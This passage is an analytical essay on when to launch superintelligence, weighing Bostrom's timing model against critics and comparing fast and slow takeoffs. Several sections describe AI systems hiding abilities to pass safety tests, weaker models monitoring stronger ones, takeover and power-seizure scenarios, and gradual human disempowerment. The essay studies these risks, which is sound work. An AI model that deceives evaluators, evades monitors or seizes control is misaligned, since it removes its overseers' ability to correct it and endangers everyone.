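He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

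(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to about 33%. Bostrom also considers improvements in quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the two thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 97% figure is a break-even point for average lifespan. At that risk, someone would have about a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and would otherwise die at once. The average is still 40 years, but few people would accept that gamble in place of 40 ordinary years. The gap between 97% and 33% is more informative, because it shows how much depends on whether superintelligence could reverse ageing. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That is fair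 if it does reverse ageing, but nobody knows yet whether it could.

### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, after researchers have made AI safer. To find the best moment, Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly death rate: *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. With 40 and 1,400 years to live, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *P* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Someone alive today can then expect this many more years of life if the launch happens at time *t*:

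*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time that person can expect to live before the launch. The second term is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best moment comes when a little more waiting gains exactly as much as it loses. In one year, safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by about *rP*. The person also gets to live through that year, a gain of *m*₁ when measured as a share of a 1,400-year life. On the other side, the person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch, and so of missing a success that had probability 1 − *P*. Waiting therefore pays as long as

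*rP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*), which rearranges to *P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

So people benefit from waiting until the probability of catastrophe falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), after which further delay harms them. Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix by setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero. If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the threshold is again 97%.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 50%. If *r* is 0.5, it is best to launch when the probability has fallen to 4.6%, after about 4.8 years. If *r* is 0.1, it is best to launch at 19.4%, after about 9.5 years. If *r* is 0.01, the rule allows a launch at any probability below 69%, so it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom's tables use the percentage by which the risk falls each year instead of *r*, so they give slightly different waits of 3.9 years at 50% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, and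 none at 1%.

Very slow safety progress favours launching at once, because each year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in that year. At *r* = 0.01, a year of waiting lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point. In the same year 2.5% of people die, and half of them, or 1.25% of the population, would have gone on to long lives if the launch had gone ahead, since it succeeds half the time. Waiting another year is no better. Waits are also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. The best wait is longest when progress is at an intermediate speed or the starting risk is very high. For example, it is 14.3 years when the starting risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year.

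The result for slow progress depends heavily on that 2.5% death rate, which is too high for the next few years. The 170,000 daily deaths come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are fairly young and their risk of dying rises later. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, a year's wait at *r* = 0.01 loses 0.4 percentage points and gains 0.5. Waiting is then worthwhile for at least a few years, until the people now alive have grown older. The lower death rate also makes the other waits longer.

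The length of the wait depends just as heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would reverse ageing. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would give a wait of about 20 years at *r* = 0.1 instead of 9.5, and 74 years at *r* = 0.01 instead of none. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure cancer and heart disease, but not ageing itself, therefore has much less reason to hurry.

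### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in steps, starting with discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. Discounting usually favours caution because it makes the distant centuries of a long life less valuable. When the risk falls by 1% a year, adding a discount rate of 3% a year to the denominator in the rule lowers the threshold for launching from 69% to 37%. For a 50% risk, the best wait then rises from none to 29 years.

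He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which shortens the wait again. Finally, he assumes that extra years are worth less the more years a person already has. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, so most people probably value years this way. The table shows the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. Each column includes the assumptions of the columns to its left.

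| Yearly fall in risk | Lifespan only | With 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Extra years count for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The best wait varies little when safety research moves quickly, but ranges from zero to 29 years when it moves slowly. Nobody has a good way to measure how quickly the probability of catastrophe is falling, so nobody knows which row applies. Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. With all of these assumptions included and the probability falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when there is still about a one in five chance that everyone dies.

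A better future shortens the wait only up to a point. In the 10% case with discounting, the best wait is still about three and a half years even if life after the launch is infinitely good, because a better future is also a reason to make sure of reaching it. A better future can also reverse the effect of discounting. If only lifespan counts, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% in the 10% case lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

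Medical progress that does not need superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk is very small, since most people alive today could expect to see it. Anyone who wants a long delay therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing. But if AI just short of superintelligence made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, waiting would become more dangerous and the best pause would be shorter.

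Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst off, which favours an earlier launch because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them cannot wait long. Under the formula, with a starting risk of 50% and *r* = 0.1, the best time to launch is immediately for someone with eight years left to live and in about 16 years for someone with 80 years left.

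One could reply that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life, so the young should come first. Giving them priority would lengthen the wait considerably. Bostrom thinks this argument confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is fairly good evidence that very old people value living longer, even in poor health.

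### An early arrival, then a pause

In the model so far, people could launch superintelligence today and safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom next separates the time until AI reaches roughly human level from any pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers would have the real system to study and could use it to help.

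In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after human-level AI arrives, then 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. From a starting risk of 50%, the best pause ranges from about four months to four years across eight scenarios, and is most often 1.3 years, which is when the rapid progress ends. The short pause therefore follows almost directly from the assumption that safety work makes the most progress at the beginning. That assumption is plausible, and Amodei gave a similar reason for wanting a slowdown now but not in 2023. But if the most serious problems took ten years to solve, the best pause could be much longer.

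If people could also choose when human-level AI arrives, bringing it forward would be best in many of the scenarios. Suppose it is five years away, the starting risk is 50%, and safety work lowers that by only 5% a year until it arrives. The best plan is to have human-level AI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which puts the launch 3.7 years earlier than with neither the speed-up nor the pause. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

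This advice supports a short timeline but not a fast takeoff. In Bostrom's metaphor, the harbor is human-level AI and the berth is superintelligence in full use. A 1.3-year pause between them would by itself make the takeoff too long to count as fast. Bostrom also expects researchers to raise the system's abilities slowly during the pause while looking for ways it fails. If automated research took AI from human level to superintelligence in three months, it would leave little time to wait at the stage when he thinks waiting is most valuable. In 2023, Altman preferred a similar combination of a short timeline and a slow takeoff.

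Delay still does harm during a takeoff. Every extra year before superintelligence postpones the cures it could find, although human-level AI might find some of them in the meantime. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a takeoff of a few years much better than one of several decades.

He warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military projects exempt from the rules, and a temporary halt could become permanent. A pause could also cause a fast takeoff. If companies stopped training large models while chips and algorithms kept improving, AI's abilities could jump when the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with models of intermediate ability.

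Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, less than the 1.3 years often needed in his own examples. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

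Safety tests could help people decide when to end a pause. Bostrom adds a series of tests that an AI fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario this shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch early when the AI keeps passing. In another it lengthens the wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years. But Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that tests stop working if an AI can recognise them and hide its abilities or intentions. Such an AI would pass most often when it was most dangerous, and each pass would bring the launch forward. Bostrom's test results therefore hold only if researchers can rule out the kind of deception he warned of in 2014.

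### Counting people who do not exist yet

The best-known argument for caution comes from Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people, so the region could hold about 10²³ people at a time. If one such population could live in each century, every second of delay in settling the region would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

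Bostrom nonetheless concludes that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years. On this reasoning, a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible should accept a delay that long to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

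The 2026 paper mostly adds numbers to a point Bostrom made in 2003, so it is less of a reversal than it seems. The 2003 paper has a section on the person-affecting view, which he says gives more weight to speed because people alive now can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to his 2014 book, lists the same point.

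Even an impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background risks against the risk of launching. Launching becomes worthwhile once another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than that year's background risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the AI risk starts at 50%, and *r* is 0.1. The best time to launch is then after 39 years, when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. In the person-affecting model, the best time is after 9.5 years, when the AI risk is still 19%. Both calculations use the same assumptions about AI, so most of the disagreement about timing here comes from whom one counts.

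Binder found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept a higher one. He therefore worries that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the overall danger, because such actors could decide to launch earlier if they had safer methods.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett rejects the argument from astronomical waste. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says that AI should arrive sooner because it would bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. He gives these effects priority because he thinks they are the only ones anyone can predict. He argues that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and that nobody would accept a devastating war for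 its supposed benefits over the next billion years.

This is a good objection to most arguments about the distant future, but extinction is an unusual case. Nobody can predict what people will want in ten thousand years, but if everyone dies this century, there will certainly be no people then. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this point to Bostrom in the discussion of his paper.

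Barnett also distinguishes an AI takeover from an asteroid strike that ends intelligent life on Earth, because AIs that killed everyone would still exist and might settle the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive, but it would not leave the universe empty, so he thinks Bostrom's enormous numbers don't apply.

Barnett describes Bostrom's argument too narrowly. Bostrom counts as existential any outcome that would destroy Earth's intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". That includes a future in which AIs fill the galaxy with factories but have no experiences worth having. Barnett replies that it is a mistake to assume only biological creatures can be conscious. He may well be right, but conscious AIs could still lead miserable lives, or care about nothing that people value. The replacement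 argument works only if the AIs that took over would probably have good lives, and the ability to defeat humanity doesn't make that likely.

He argues more convincingly that a delay helps the distant future only if it changes which kind of AI eventually takes charge. If it only postpones the same outcome by ten years, the billion years after that are no different. People who favour delay for the sake of future generations therefore need to show that safety researchers would use the time well. For people alive today, a delay with no lasting effect would still mean ten more years of life, but also ten more years without AI's cures.

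Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments fit the rough threshold of 0.8 points per year of delay. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die during a decade's delay, which is too high, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 620 million in ten years. That is still far more than the 80 million deaths that one percentage point represents. Many possible delays fall between his two examples, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how much each year reduces the risk. If Amodei is right that one or two years might reduce it greatly, Barnett's own standard would support the delay.

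Barnett thinks a year's delay would achieve very little. He considers extinction unlikely, and he argues that technologies become safe through use. Engineers made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics safer by watching them fail in ordinary conditions and fixing the next version. He sees the same pattern in AI models, which have become better at following instructions and keeping to their guidelines. He sees no evidence that their good behaviour is faked.

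This argument works well for failures that humanity survives. An air crash kills the people on one aeroplane, and investigators can use what they learn to make later flights safer. But if an AI took control of the world at its first serious failure, nobody would get to build a safer version. Barnett's evidence has also weakened since he published the essay in January. The Hugging Face break-in in July showed that models can behave well in ordinary use and still misbehave seriously elsewhere, though it does not prove that well-behaved models are pretending.

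Learning from use also takes time, so this part of Barnett's case fits badly with a fast takeoff. A commenter on his essay agreed that society adapts to technology as it spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very quick. People could find many of a model's faults if it stayed in use for a year before a much stronger one replaced it, but very few if a stronger one arrived every week. Barnett's argument is a good reason to release AI early and in small steps, which again means a short timeline and a slow takeoff.

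Another commenter suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools, such as the biology program AlphaFold, while slowing down general-purpose models. Barnett doubts that this would bring the cures, because medical progress needs factories, trials and supply chains as well as discoveries. He thinks general-purpose agents would help far more, but that the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, people cannot have most of the benefits while postponing most of the risk. If specialised tools can slow ageing, however, people would lose much less by delaying general-purpose models.

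### Consent and what people want

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he objects strongly to Bostrom's timing paper. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his 2025 paper, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a bridge that is starting to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. AI companies, he writes, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

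Comparing superintelligence to surgery makes this complaint more serious. A patient decides whether to have an operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. But an 80-year-old who wants to take the risk of superintelligence cannot do so without imposing it on every 20-year-old.

Häggström recognises that medical consent cannot simply be copied, because no large project could ever go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his later essay, he says a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum.

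Bostrom answered a similar objection from Jan Kulveit in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that a patient normally makes the final decision, but someone else can still analyse the risks to help the patient choose. His paper describes the consequences of different dates, regardless of who should choose the date. He also expects that the people and institutions that decide will not be the most legitimate ones, so he wants to know how others could influence them for the better.

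This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it does not justify a company acting on the results. People who will die during a delay have not consented to it either, but a majority vote would be fair to them too, since voters could choose an early launch. Most people also see a difference between failing to rescue someone and putting that person in danger, and a company that launches superintelligence puts people in danger.

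Someone who accepts a risk once has not agreed to take it repeatedly. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for advanced AI and its help against other dangers. If people accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. Bostrom's model has a single launch. He thinks its main lessons carry over to a gradual process, but anyone who applied his thresholds to each release separately would accept a much higher total risk than he calculated.

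Häggström also thinks the paper ignores what people want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He expects them to rudely dismiss the question rather than accept even a 1% chance. This is a guess, and polls about the future that AI companies promise are better evidence than his intuition or Bostrom's. But he is right that the model accounts for people's own years of life and leaves out most of their other wishes.

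Bostrom considers people's wish for others to live. Grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He agrees that people also want the world not to end, but says this belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not written.

The people who hope that humanity continues are alive today, so a person-affecting view that counts their preferences would have to include that hope rather than postpone it. The simple model omits this hope. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model is therefore indifferent between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would call both horrifying, but many would think the first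 worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

How much people care about this is uncertain. Bostrom told Habryka that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts to future generations. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about the future is very different from not caring whether there is one. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He expected nearly all to call it a catastrophe, although on the view in Bostrom's paper it would hardly matter.

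In Habryka's other example, an earlier generation that counted only its own members would have had reason to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He compares this view to that of someone who will kill anyone to stay alive. The comparison is unfair, since a person-affecting view counts everyone alive equally, and some people hold it because they think helping those who exist matters more than creating new people. But the example shows why few people would want to decide the timing of superintelligence on this view alone. Bostrom says he would not, and compares the view to one group in a "moral parliament", whose interests should count alongside others.

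Häggström objects that this lets Bostrom defend the paper as a calculation from one standpoint while readers conclude that AI should be developed quickly. Kulveit expected the same. Bostrom said this was plausible, and that the same was true of much of his other writing. The paper contains support for both readings. It calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on a person-affecting view, but it also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Someone who remembers only "swift to harbor" would also miss the second half of the advice, which is about takeoff.

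## Is a fast transition more dangerous than a slow one?

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in January 2030 whatever anyone does, and that superintelligence could follow either six months or eight years later. Many people who study AI risk think the eight-year transition would be safer. They are probably right, although some dangers grow the longer the transition lasts. Bostrom's model usually favours some delay between human-level AI and superintelligence, but it takes the pace of safety work as given, and that pace probably depends on how quickly AI is changing.

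### Time to find and fix mistakes

A slow transition leaves more time to learn from use in the way Barnett describes. If each round of finding faults and training a better model takes four months, there is time for 24 rounds in an eight-year transition but only one in a six-month transition.

In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave two more reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. First, safety researchers do not know what form very powerful AI will take, so some of their work may be useless. During a slow takeoff they could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread through society, as it has with climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times larger. These multipliers are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound, and both concern and safety work have started to grow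 since 2014.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives a more technical reason. The most workable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker models that people trust to monitor stronger ones, help train them, and protect important computer systems against them. This works best when the gap in capability is small. If AI improves very quickly, the newest model may be far more capable than the last one that anybody had time to test properly.

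All of this assumes that lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI, but they may not. If an AI behaved well only while it was weak, as Bostrom feared, even 24 rounds of correction could leave its most important fault uncorrected.

The argument that a fast transition is more dangerous also assumes that safety work needs calendar time. In a fast takeoff, AI would speed up safety research too. Six months with millions of AI researchers might produce more safety research than eight years with a few thousand human researchers. But AI speeds up research most easily where answers are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether an AI has good aims. People would also have to decide how far to trust safety research done by the systems it was meant to make safe.

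### Whether weaker AI would give a warning

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, though he puts the chance of a fast one at about a third. He argues mainly that developers will be able to build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before they can build one that is excellent at it. The mediocre AI would still be worth a lot of money, so it would change the economy before the excellent one existed. Ships, computers and chess programs all improved gradually.

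If Christiano is right that takeoff will be gradual, people will see that something enormous is happening before it becomes deadly, and governments will have time to respond. Scott Alexander, who summarised Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds that such a takeoff would be as messy as ordinary politics, with many chances for people to influence it but nobody in control.

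Yudkowsky replies by citing human evolution. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years without much effect on the planet. Then one more increase, proportionally about as large as the one from monkeys to chimpanzees, led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answers that evolution did not select for scientific ability, whereas AI companies are trying to produce useful AI. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. Its sales would then jump, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies have strong reasons not to leave such easy gains unused, so Christiano's argument is stronger.

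Yudkowsky's other reply is stronger because it works even if progress is smooth. He imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Few people notice when it goes from 5 to 15, but going from 66 to 200 transforms the world. The growth rate never changes, yet the part that matters to people takes only about a year.

The economy might not show what was happening either. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for longer than it took to get from those cars to superintelligence. An AI might also hide its abilities. If its IQ was 200, doubled every six months, and had to reach 800 to defeat humanity, it would only have to appear harmless for a year. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could be quicker than a jumpy one, because each improvement along the way helps with the next.

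Events in 2026 fit parts of both views. Incidents involving weaker AI, including the Hugging Face break-in, served as warnings and led more than a thousand AI company employees to ask for a way to slow down. But these warnings came long before world output was growing by 19% a year, the rate that would double it in four years, so anyone waiting for Christiano's economic signal would have missed them. A slow takeoff makes warnings more likely, but people may still not act on them. President Trump rejected a slowdown within a day of Amodei's proposal.

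### How a short lead could become a permanent one

Speed also affects the size of the leading developer's advantage. Suppose that AI becomes 1,000 times as capable during the transition, on some measure, and that the leader is always three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the transition takes eight years, the leader's AI is about 24% more capable than the rival's. If it takes six months, the leader's AI is about 32 times as capable.

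A similar thing could happen to whole economies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider growth that keeps getting faster, such as an economy of size e^(*t*²) at time *t*. If one country is one unit of time ahead of another on this path, its economy is larger by a factor of

e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t*+1),

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. So in a very fast takeoff a country could fall hopelessly behind without doing anything worse than starting a little late.

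The leader could use a temporary advantage to buy up minerals, land and sites for power stations, or to influence the rules in its favour. It could also build an army. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with drones and AI administrators that obeyed every command would not need those people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could seize power this way before an AI could do so by itself, because it is easier for an AI to help people who already have some power. Better alignment would not necessarily prevent this, since the ruler would want obedient machines.

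A lead becomes permanent only if the leader turns better AI into physical power before anyone catches up. The leader could fail to do this if rivals steal its model or copy its methods, or if weapons and factories take years to build however good the designs are. A large lead does give the leading developer time for the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, to take extra precautions. But everyone else would then depend on that developer being careful and well-intentioned, and no rival would be strong enough to restrain it if it wasn't.

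Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to leave several developers with powerful AI, because competitors would have time to catch up and companies would sell copies of their systems. They are not sure this would be better overall, but it would probably preserve more of the existing balance of power. The world would also depend less on any single AI behaving well.

### A century of decisions in ten years

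Laws and treaties may adapt more slowly than anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They use a standard model from growth economics, in which technology grows each year at the rate

*g* = *α* × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4).

Here *S* is the amount of research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and *α* is a constant. The first exponent is below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The second is negative because discoveries get harder to find as technology advances.

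Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which in this model keeps technology growing at a steady 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because the easy discoveries run out ten times as quickly. Ten years of that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, so by the end of the decade it has to be about 620 times what it was before the jump.

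AI could supply far more than that. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI's research effort still grows fivefold each year after it matches the human total. After ten years it is about ten million times as large, which in the model produces more than 300 years of progress.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the research effort required to 10,000 times as much, and their conservative scenario still easily exceeds that. But in a footnote they consider a harsher case, where many experiments must run one after another and extra researchers soon have little to do. Ten million times the effort is then only just enough for a century of progress in a decade, even if discoveries do not get harder, and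 they concede that their case is no longer clear.

They also average progress over all fields, so a century's worth of progress could be mostly in mathematics and computer science. That would give legislatures much less to deal with than a century's worth of new weapons, but it would also cure fewer diseases.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show how such a pace would affect decisions. In this imagined decade, the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier. Since people would not think any faster, the decade would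 be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Even a slow takeoff lasting ten years could therefore be too quick for existing institutions. A six-month takeoff would end before many legislatures finished debating a bill.

AI advisers could help institutions speed up by drafting laws and predicting their effects, and governments can act within days in an emergency. But even under pressure to hurry during a pandemic, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. Emergency powers also let fewer people make decisions, which would make it easier for someone to seize control.

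MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to lengthen the transition. The leading country could gain enough of a lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Governments could require safety tests before each release, preferably in every country at once. Or developers could start the transition earlier and use up the easy software improvements, leaving AI less room to improve itself suddenly later.

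Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, also wants to avoid an intelligence explosion. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks this would slow China as well, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress.

A commenter on the 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objects that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The objection is strongest if a few more discoveries would let AI improve itself enormously on existing computers, since limits on new data centres would then do little. But if each improvement needs large experiments, governments could slow the transition considerably by limiting those experiments.

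### How a slow takeoff could be worse

A sudden jump in AI capabilities can be easier to refuse than a gradual increase. Physicists calculated whether the first atomic test in 1945 could ignite the atmosphere, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, studied whether their new collider could destroy the Earth. In both cases people could point to one event and settle whether it was safe before it happened. In a slow takeoff, each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and every harmless release makes the next one look safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "boiling the frog" problem. They suggest that people agree in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

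But a clear threshold helps only if the people who can see it are willing to stop. In the fastest scenarios, AI crosses it inside one company within weeks, and outsiders find out later. The physicists went ahead after their calculations reassured them, so neither case shows what they would have done if the answer had been doubtful. Thresholds can also be useful in a slow takeoff, though they may be blurry, as Anthropic's early-warning threshold was.

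A slow takeoff also exposes people for longer to other dangers, including the wars and engineered pandemics that AI just short of superintelligence might make more likely. Forethought suggests that superintelligence might end these dangers by inventing defences or helping countries reach a stable agreement. If they carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance would be 0.5% over a six-month takeoff and 7.7% over an eight-year one. The slow takeoff would then be safer only if it lowered the risk from AI itself by more than seven percentage points.

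This calculation assumes that the yearly risk is the same at either speed, which is unlikely. Much of the danger comes from particular inventions, such as a method for making a new virus, and a fast takeoff would produce the same inventions in fewer years, making each year more dangerous. It would also raise the yearly risk of war, because a country that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage within months has more reason to attack at once than one that expects a gradual shift over a decade. The argument for a fast takeoff is strongest for dangers that have little to do with AI, such as a natural pandemic, but their yearly risk is much lower.

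In a slow takeoff, more groups are likely to obtain dangerous systems, because rivals have time to catch up and models have time to leak. If each of 50 groups independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. Some groups might also try to cause one deliberately. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, somebody used it to build "ChaosGPT", an AI agent with deliberately destructive goals. It was too weak to do much harm, but a stronger version might be able to.

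The danger of a slow takeoff with many developers depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Swarms of small armed drones currently cost much less to build than to stop, which favours attackers. Computer security is less clear, because defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and fix weaknesses first. If defenders got each new system a few months before everyone else, a slow takeoff could be fairly safe even with many developers. In a fast takeoff there would be fewer groups to worry about, but also less time to build defences against any of them.

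### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose control without any attack or accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI slowly became a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role, but never rebelled or improved suddenly.

They first explain that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these systems cannot run without people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies.

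If AI did nearly all the work, companies and governments would no longer depend on people's labor, and a strike would not stop anything. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that did not. A government that got most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what voters wanted. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising to prevent any reversal. People might stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make them replaceable sooner.

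At first people might still live well on investments or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could turn into absolute disempowerment if AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities. Making each AI obedient would not prevent either outcome, because companies would still tell their AIs to replace people if competitors were doing so.

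The argument assumes that AI will replace people almost everywhere and that people have no other lasting source of power. The second assumption is open to doubt. Retired people produce little, but they have great political influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in countries that working people still run and defend. That is true, but it means nobody has yet seen what happens to the political rights of a whole population when it stops working.

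Gradual disempowerment is a good reason not to relax during a slow takeoff, but a weaker reason to prefer a fast one. Even if people kept control of AI through a six-month takeoff, companies would have the same reasons to replace people with AI afterwards, and people would have had less time to prepare. A slow takeoff is worse in this respect only if people don't notice the change because it is slow.

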